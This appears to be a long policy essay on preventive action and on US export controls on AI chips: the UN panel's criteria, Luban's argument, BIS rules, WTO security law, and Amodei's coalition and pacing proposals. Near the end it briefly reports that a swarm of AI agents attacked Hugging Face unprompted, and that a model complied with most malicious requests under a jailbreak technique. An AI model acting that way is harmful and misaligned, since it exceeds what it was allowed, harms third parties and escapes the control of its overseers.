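The UN panel reserved decisions on distant threats for the Security Council and would not let a coalition take the Council's place. If the Council refuses to act, the panel argued, "there will be, by definition, time to pursue other strategies", such as negotiation and deterrence, and the state can ask again later. The panel rejected a unilateral right to act because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". In *When is it right to fight?*, panel member Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, objected to leaving the country that strikes as the sole judge of whether a threat exists. *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Washington had hoped for a broader reading of self-defence.

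The panel proposed five criteria for any decision to use force:

- **Seriousness of threat:** the danger is clear and grave enough to justify force on the face of it.
- **Proper purpose:** the main aim is to stop that danger, whatever other motives are present.
- **Last resort:** the Council has explored every non-military option and has reasonable grounds for thinking that none will work.
- **Proportional means:** the scale, length and intensity of the action are the minimum necessary.
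- **Balance of consequences:** the action has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

For preventive action, the panel also wanted credible evidence of capability and specific intent. The criteria came largely from *The Responsibility to Protect*, a 2001 report by an international commission, according to The Japan Times' *Intervention based on rules* (2005). The panel did not expect the criteria to settle every case, but hoped they would make agreement more likely and unilateral action rarer. It wanted the Council and the General Assembly to endorse them in formal resolutions, but governments did not adopt them at the UN's 2005 world summit.

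The panel's weakest point is its claim that a distant threat leaves time for other strategies. An attack may be years away while the last chance to prevent it is only weeks away, as Israel argued about Osirak. With AI, that chance might come just before a developer publishes a model's weights. Afterward there would still be time to try other strategies, but some of them may no longer work.

The criteria also leave the veto in place, so a permanent member can ignore all five when it votes.

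### Luban's argument against a general right

Luban judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He rejects a rule that lets any state start a war over an emerging threat whenever fighting now looks better than fighting later. His three reasons apply even if every government is honest.

Luban argues that a rule letting states attack on their own estimate of a future threat would permit too many wars. India and Pakistan could attack each other, and during the Cold War either superpower could have struck first whenever it had a temporary advantage. The rule would also permit wars where judgement is least reliable, because reasonable people disagree about distant risks and even the threatening state's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years. Finally, it would make rivals more dangerous to each other. If one country may attack another because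 of its private estimate of the future, the second has good reason to see the first as a threat, which then gives the second the right to attack. Governments that exaggerate threats make these problems worse, but Luban puts less weight on dishonesty.

Luban allows a narrow exception for what he calls rogue states. Such a state is militaristic, has an ideology that approves of violence and has acted on it, and is building up the means to threaten others. Hitler's Germany met this description several years before the war. Luban would treat an attack by such a state as imminent if it was very probable, say 80%, even if it was not about to happen.

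Luban warns against reaching an 80% probability of attack by combining the risk over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of one within N years is 1 − 0.9^N, which reaches 80% after slightly more than fifteen years. By this method, almost any hostile country becomes an imminent threat if a planner looks far enough ahead. But a 10% annual chance suggests that the country probably does not intend to attack, and Luban wants evidence of its actual policies and intentions.

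Luban allows only the likely victim to use the exception. Iraqi weapons, had they existed, would most likely have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so in his view the United States and Britain had no right to attack on that ground. He also excludes dangers that do not come from deliberate acts. The exception would therefore not cover an AI company that might lose control of its system, however great the danger, because neither the company nor its government intends an attack.

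Luban's criteria for a rogue state are fairly clear, but the state that feels threatened applies them. Iran and Israel could each say that the other has a long record of violence and is arming itself.

| | UN panel | Buchanan and Keohane | Luban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | The Security Council | The Council, or a coalition of democracies if the Council is blocked | The likely victim |
| On what evidence? | Credible evidence of capability and intent | A case presented beforehand and checked afterwards | A violent record and a hostile military build-up |
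| Who is exempt? | The five permanent members, through the veto | Nobody formally, but democracies can judge other states | Nobody formally, but weak states could seldom use the right |
| What do the restricted receive? | Nothing specified | Possible compensation for unjustified action | Nothing specified |
| Who can review it? | The Council | An impartial body | Nobody specified |

### Do these tests suit milder restrictions?

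Refusing to sell a computer chip causes far smaller losses than a war, so even a tiny probability of harm can satisfy p × H > C. In the invented example, a government could refuse to supply all forty countries without ever needing a judge. The formula therefore gives outsiders little protection against mild measures, especially if the government counts only its own losses in C. The government should also count what the restricted countries lose, such as better medicine or defences against cyberattack.

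The panel's criteria of seriousness, proportional means and balance of consequences apply to export controls with little change. Proper purpose matters even more than in war, because a government can cite security to justify a trade restriction that protects its own country's companies. The last-resort criterion makes little sense here, since governments use export controls to avoid harsher measures. A better test would be whether a narrower restriction, on one product or one buyer, would work as well.

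The panel also suggested safeguards for UN sanctions: a way for people to challenge their listing, better procedures for humanitarian exemptions, regular assessments of the harm to civilians, and an audit of how officials run the sanctions. These safeguards suit export controls better than the criteria for war do, because a restriction on trade can last for decades.

Buchanan and Keohane's review would be easier to apply to technology restrictions than to war in one respect and harder in another. It would be easier because a government can compensate a company for lost sales but cannot compensate the victims of a mistaken war. It would be harder because reviewers would have less access to evidence. The Iraq Survey Group could search Iraq because an army had occupied it, but reviewers would have no such access after ten years of chip controls. An expiry date is more practical. The restriction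 would lapse unless the government that imposed it persuaded the reviewers, with fresh evidence, to renew it.

Luban's first two objections are much weaker here, because refusing a sale kills nobody directly and states do it routinely. His third objection, that prevention makes rivals more dangerous to each other, still applies. He doesn't count economic threats as grounds for war, partly because doing so would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, as Japan depended on imports that the American navy could cut off. The United States had already cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941. American officials meant the embargo to restrain Japan without a war, but Japan's leaders decided to fight before their reserves ran out.

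## United States controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, so the policy works only if American law applies to goods that never enter the United States.

### How one country can restrict the rest

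The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. TSMC prints the finest circuits on these chips with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. TSMC also relies on American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research for other equipment, and chip designers mostly use American software. A country that loses access to any of these suppliers needs years to replace it.

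Washington uses this dependence to claim authority over foreign factories. Its "foreign direct product" rules cover goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. For an AI chip, the rules work roughly like this:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip with American machines and software.
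2. The chip then falls under US export law if it is powerful enough and is going to a restricted country or company.
3. The seller needs a licence from BIS, even if no American takes part in the sale.
4. A factory that ignores the rule can lose its American machines, spare parts and repairs, and would soon have to stop work.

In 1946 Lilienthal's consultants wanted an international body to own the world's uranium. The scarce inputs to AI are owned by private companies in several countries. The United States government decides who may buy what these companies make, but it needs some help from allies. For example, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019.

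### A military aim and a ban on a whole country

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says they aimed to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling. BIS expected these services to use AI for military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

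Chinese buyers soon got restricted goods through other countries. In October 2023 BIS therefore required licences for exports to about forty countries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Officials would normally approve sales to Vietnam or Saudi Arabia and refuse sales to China. BIS also required a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever its offices were.

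BIS justified the controls on military grounds, but it did not have to show that a particular buyer worked with the army. A Chinese video-game company needed the same licence as a missile laboratory. BIS had a practical reason for this, since chips are easy to pass on and the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. But BIS was judging buyers mainly by nationality, so it would have turned away the same companies even if nearly all of them were harmless.

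### The diffusion framework of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the entire world. Its "diffusion framework" sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | About 120, including India, Israel and Poland | A cap for each country, with ways to raise it |
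| Restricted | Macau and more than twenty countries under US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Officials normally refuse |

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the exempt allies. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights).

#### What Poland could have bought

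BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

Each middle-group country could import 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and this allowance had to last until the end of 2027. Dividing it by 15,832 gives about 49,900 H100s for all of Poland. In 2024 a single American company, xAI, had installed about 100,000 of them in one data centre in Memphis. Poland had several ways to get more:

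| Buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One university or small company | 26.9 million a year, outside the cap | 1,700 a year |
| All other Polish buyers together | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same buyers, after an agreement between the two governments | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One Polish company with US security certification | More than 4.7 billion | 300,000 |

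The last row follows from Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), which puts the limit for a certified company at over six times the national cap. Certification required strict security and a new review of any business with embargoed countries. Poland could also rent computing power from American companies. Those companies could place up to 7% of their controlled chips in Poland if they obtained their own certification.

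The cap would have allowed fewer chips each year as chips improved. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same 790 million would have allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

#### Why Poland and not Germany?

Poland belongs to the European Union and to NATO, which commits the United States to defend it. BIS nevertheless put it in the middle group, below Germany, and seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside the exempt group. BIS wrote in general terms about the risk that chips would reach China, but it set no fixed test that would have shown Poland or any other middle-group country what to change to become exempt.

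BIS had a reasonable case for capping countries as well as companies. It pointed out that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and a national cap limits the damage if inspectors miss some of these purchases. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, promised to keep sharing AI's benefits with partner countries. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the framework "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

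The framework was also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, a purpose that is harder to defend to outsiders. BIS justified it by citing the US export control law of 2018, which treats keeping America's lead in technology as a matter of national security. If a lead counts as security, a government can describe almost any restriction on a competitor as defence. Poland, for example, could have met every security standard and still threatened that lead by building a successful AI industry.

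### Withdrawal, and chips for China

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it and not enforce it in the meantime. The older controls on China stayed. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports a BIS warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export law. BIS was now discouraging other countries from buying Chinese chips as well as limiting sales of American ones.

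Washington replaced published caps with country-by-country negotiations. It authorised chips for some Middle Eastern countries that the framework would have capped, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). These countries benefited from the change. But middle-group governments could no longer look up their caps in advance, and a country's access now depended on what it could offer Washington.

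The withdrawal also left companies unsure for a year whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied. It was unclear whether these firms had been able to buy advanced chips in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement covered these firms.

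Meanwhile Washington had relaxed the ban on China itself. In January 2026 BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The exporter had to show, among other things, that:

- American customers would not go short;
- its shipments of the product to China would stay within half of what it sold to American customers;
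- the buyer had adequate security and screened its own customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

The testing also brought the Taiwanese-made chips into the United States, where the government charged a 25% import tariff on them. The government therefore earned money from exports it had recently described as a threat to national security.

A serious argument for selling older chips is that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's products have less reason to improve Huawei's, while American companies keep the newest generation for themselves. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might get Nvidia's current Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. The ban would then deliberately delay sales of those chips rather than prevent them. But BIS had refused sales of H200s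 on the ground that they would strengthen China's armed forces, and China had done nothing since to make that less likely.

The United States also used some controls to bargain with China. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A government can reasonably trade away a restriction, but doing so makes it harder to persuade others that the restriction was necessary.

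### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. A company in Shanghai could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there without importing anything. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this and formally ends the diffusion framework.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked sites. If a data centre's operator refuses to identify its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use, so suppliers have to do much of the judging. The rule can also apply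 to chips already in place. An operator may need permission if it later starts serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos for customers, is exempt if the company files a report. The exemption is sensible, but it weakens the argument for judging buyers by nationality. If BIS can accept a report on how a Chinese shopping site uses its chips, it could try accepting one from a Chinese hospital.

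BIS also introduced a licence requirement for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS judged Singapore high-risk just as the country signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

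Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the licence in these five countries, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence to install chips that an American competitor can install nearby without one. One real difference between them is that American prosecutors can reach the American company more easily. But being based in the United States does not remove the risk of diversion. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, in a case about illegally diverting servers to China.

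### Who judges, and who can appeal

Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decide on export licences after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A committee of the same departments and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to put on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. The committee needs "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe a company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Involvement in making advanced chips can be enough, and was among the reasons BIS gave when it added 140 entities in December 2024.

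The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so any member can keep a company on the list, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can keep an open-ended measure in place. A blacklisted company can ask the committee to reconsider, but cannot appeal its decision within the department. A company that is refused a licence can appeal to the head of BIS, the agency that refused it. Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual court review of government decisions, leaving only narrow grounds for a challenge, such as a breach of the Constitution. A foreign government has no right to appeal BIS's choice of group for its country.

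The November rule showed how much the judgement of a threat depends on which officials make it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Days earlier, the treasury secretary had disclosed that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion of chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that when Trump was asked about the split, he said one side wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted a "blowup", and both views were acceptable.

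The government may also have exceeded its legal powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise cloud companies that export law did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that authority, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. BIS appeared to claim the authority in the November rule without waiting for the Senate.

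Two other bills would change who judges:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would treat sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress, which would have thirty days to block a sale by joint resolution. A House committee approved the bill in January 2026.
- **The MATCH Act** concerns the machines that make chips. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to match American restrictions. If they missed it, Washington would extend its own rules to their companies.

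OVERWATCH would make Congress, which answers to voters, a second judge of the threat, though a president could veto its resolution. MATCH would leave allied governments with less say. If they did not adopt the American judgement as their own law, the United States could impose it on their companies. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the next Congress meets in January 2027.

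### The security exception in trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning exports or discriminating between one another. But Article XXI of the main trade agreement lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, arms traffic or other goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

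The United States has long argued that this exception is self-judging, so that a WTO panel has nothing left to decide once a government invokes it. A panel rejected that view in 2019. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. The panel reasoned in three steps:

1. The panel itself decides whether an emergency exists. It has to be something like armed conflict, acute tension or general instability around a state, and an ordinary political or economic dispute is not enough.
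2. The state defines its essential security interests, but in good faith. The less the emergency resembles war, the more the state has to explain.
3. The state judges what is necessary, but its measure must have at least a plausible connection to those interests.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly met the first condition and the transit ban plausibly related to that conflict. The decision still matters for other countries because, under it, a government cannot end a case merely by invoking security.

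China complained to the WTO about the chip controls in December 2022. The United States agreed to talk but said the WTO could not review questions of national security, and the WTO has not ruled on the complaint. Under the 2019 reasoning, which requires only a plausible security justification, the United States would have a fair chance of defending its restrictions on China because armed forces use AI chips, but it would have had much more trouble defending a cap on chip exports to Poland.

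A ruling would probably change little. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. When panels ruled in 2022 that American steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify for the security exception, the United States appealed to this empty body, so the rulings never took effect. In practice, any country willing to do the same can decide for itself whether the exception covers its measures.

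### What the controls have achieved

Most of the available figures are estimates, because Chinese companies have little reason to publish how many American chips they use.

A 2025 survey by researchers including staff of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development, found that about 75% of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers in its data was in the United States and 15% was in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers and may have missed many in China.

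**Chinese chip production.** The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, put the total computing power of Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, and forecast 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei was making more chips each year, but he expected Nvidia's output to grow much faster.

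The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is almost three times the number of chips the diffusion framework would have allowed Poland over three years.

**Renting.** The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimates that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which reports the estimate, also cites a former OpenAI researcher's claim on social media that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim does not show whether the companies smuggled or rented the chips.

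Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which many saw as a major step towards closing the gap.

### Did the controls buy a lead?

The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. A comparison of each country's best model doesn't measure how many users developers can serve, so the seven-month lag may understate the American advantage.

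Still, seven months is a small gap given how far China is behind in chips. Smuggled and rented chips explain part of this. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, since a follower can read published research and train on the answers of a rival's model. The gap alone can't show whether the controls kept China from catching up or made little difference, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

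Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. They point out that Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips and had little interest in Huawei's weaker ones. Once Washington had shown it could cut them off, buying Chinese chips became a sensible precaution. In January 2026, as the United States was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese officials reportedly told companies to buy them only when necessary.

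This resembles the argument that Israel's raid on Osirak started Iraq's secret weapons programme, but the evidence is weaker here. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced targets for self-sufficiency in 2015, years before the AI chip controls. The controls probably made an existing programme larger and more urgent. Withholding finished chips created demand for Chinese substitutes and probably gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win, but the restrictions on chip-making machines held back the factories that were supposed to supply those customers.

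The US government could defend these controls as a way to gain time, but it has not explained what the time is for. A seven-month lead would be useful for strengthening defences against cyberattack before rivals had similar models, but much less useful if American developers spent it racing one another.

### The cost to other countries

The rivalry between the United States and China also harms third countries that did not cause it. Most analysts expect Malaysia to lose most from the November rule, because it gained most from the boom in data centres for Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The same analysis notes a loophole that still lets Chinese companies lease data centres in the United States. If the loophole remains, the rule moves some of Malaysia's business to the United States, which gives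 Malaysians reason to doubt that its purpose is security.

The Malaysian government was already preparing to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington could have encouraged such measures by promising to lift the licence requirement from any country that adopted them. Instead, the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and blacklisting if countries tolerate evasion.

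Resentment matters because the controls depend on other governments' cooperation. American officials cannot inspect every warehouse in Johor, and a government that feels unfairly treated has less reason to inspect them itself. It may also buy Chinese chips once they are good enough. For now, Nvidia's chips are so much better that most countries will accept American conditions, but according to the substitution argument, this advantage will shrink.

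China has leverage too, because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chip-makers need, including gallium and germanium. It banned their export to the United States, then suspended the ban during the trade truce. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If China renews the ban, it can cite its own essential security interests, and on the American reading of Article XXI no WTO panel could question that claim.

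## A coalition of democracies and the Pax Silica group

The United States can enforce its chip controls only with help from the countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them. So far it has mostly got that help through pressure and separate deals. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a lasting coalition of democracies that would share AI chips among its members and withhold them from adversaries. The State Department had already launched a group with a partly similar purpose, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI. In November 2026 ten states signed a joint declaration under its name, including two with hereditary rulers, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

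### From "entente" to coalition

Amodei first described the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it an "entente strategy". Democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, develop it quickly and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported them. Eventually, their adversaries would also be better off accepting this bargain than continuing to compete. He returned to the entente in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

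The fullest version is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay of June 2026. Members of the coalition would:

- share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other, and work together to deny them to adversaries;
- adopt compatible safety rules for AI models and cooperate against people who misuse them;
- spread AI's benefits, for example by coordinating how they approve new drugs;
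- defend each other with AI, and against adversaries' AI;
- reject the use of AI for repression and adopt safeguards against it at home;
- help each other cope with job losses.

The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, the coalition would contain and outcompete the regimes still committed to repression.

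Amodei's coalition is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because a country could join by changing how it behaves. The treaty's cut-off date made India's conduct irrelevant to whether it counted as a nuclear-weapon state. But the coalition is fairer only if someone writes down the standards for entry and applies them evenly.

### Would a lead be decisive?

Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to making drones, and so on. He writes that a country with such AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

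Three years is much longer than any lead the policy is likely to produce. Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese developers from training on the answers of American models, and as a result leads by 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months and win customers in poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. If progress speeds up, two years may matter as much as three would today, but that is a further forecast.

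Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he asks how a slight lead in AI models would produce military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and minerals should matter so little. This is a good objection because even if ten million geniuses designed an excellent drone, someone would still have to build it, and China has far more factories.

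The second part of the argument concerns repression, which has always required people to watch and arrest other people. Anthropic warns that powerful AI may remove that need. A dictatorship might then last much longer than earlier ones, because it would no longer depend on soldiers being willing to fire on a crowd. This danger is serious, but it exists in democracies too, as Amodei accepts. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

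Withholding chips would also do little about repression that doesn't require a frontier model. Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, China, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Chip controls might limit the further growth of such surveillance, though.

Anthropic's third argument is that a close race makes everyone careless, because companies skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate. It reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common technique to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to restrict careless developers, but a coalition that restricted whole countries would not reward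 a Chinese developer for becoming more careful.

### Who certifies a democracy?

Amodei does not say who would decide which countries qualify. The founding members could vote on each applicant, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India shows how easily a group's exceptions can look like favours to friends.

The coalition could instead use a published ranking. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, called India "partly free" in 2025, while the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classes it as an electoral autocracy. A coalition that followed V-Dem would exclude India, the world's most populous country, which Washington wants as a partner. It would also have to expel members whose ratings fell, which governments would probably find reasons to avoid.

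A test of conduct would be better, and Amodei's essay outlines part of one. He would require members to have safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data for surveillance. He says American law still allows those purchases, so the United States would have to change its law to qualify. But he does not suggest that the founders should pass the test before they start withholding chips from others.

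It is also unclear what would bind the members. Each would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and the essay mentions no treaty, court or procedure for expulsion. Amodei is much more careful about government power at home, where he would let the state block an AI model only for four named risks, after outside testing, and with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He offers no such protection to countries outside the coalition. Buchanan and Keohane at least wanted an impartial body to review what their coalition of democracies had done.

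Members would enforce the bargain by threatening to cut off each other's supplies. The Netherlands could withhold machines and the United States could withhold chips, but most members would have little to withhold and might have no frontier AI of their own. In Anthropic's preferred future, all the leading developers are American, so the allies would have to buy or rent what they needed. Their access would depend on the US government, which cut off allied citizens along with everyone else in its June 2026 order.

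### What Amodei changed in September

By September Amodei was more worried about the AI systems themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
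2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step is a change from June, when a rival could join the coalition by meeting its standards or face containment. In September, Amodei wanted democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments as they are. But he still supported keeping advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considered an agreement on a worldwide pause unlikely and wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" so that they could slow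 down.

Arithmetic shows why Amodei wants both. If democracies lead by L months and delay their next models by d months while China carries on, their lead shrinks to L − d. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. A twelve-month delay would put China five months ahead if the democracies' lead were seven months, but would leave them a year ahead if it were 24. The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down too if they had less to copy. Still, a delay as long as Amodei wants would require either a much bigger lead or China's agreement.

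Seeking a bigger lead may make agreement harder. Anthropic argues that talks with China are most promising when the United States is far ahead, because it then has more influence. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent, because the United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946 and still got no agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat can work only if Washington is willing to withdraw it once China agrees. In his June essay, Amodei offers to lift the restrictions only for countries that meet the coalition's standards.

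The tone of the September essay may not help either. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci objected to descriptions of China as "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He accepted that the case for export controls might be sound, but thought governments would more easily agree on what they all stood to lose. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

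President Trump also rejected the slowdown. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". If the United States uses its lead to go faster, nobody gains extra time for safety work, and other countries will have gone without chips for America's advantage.

Amodei has since proposed rules that would restrict American companies whatever China does. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Such rules would narrow the exemption that the restricting group keeps for itself.

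### Can a closed group control a worldwide danger?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026), a former UN official, welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but thinks the proposed coalition is too small for the danger Amodei describes. He points out that an engineered virus would kill people in member and non-member countries alike. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger arises, and some of those will be outside the coalition. Ryan also thinks countries need to help write the rules they are expected to follow. Amodei mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak hospitals and poor defences against cyberattack.

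Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards, and a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The best reply is that this could take too long. Ryan himself recalls that governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the ban on biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start early this time. But Amodei thinks AI may reach the level of his "country of geniuses" in a year or two. A few countries could agree on safety tests much sooner than the whole General Assembly, and their rules would cover most of the leading developers.

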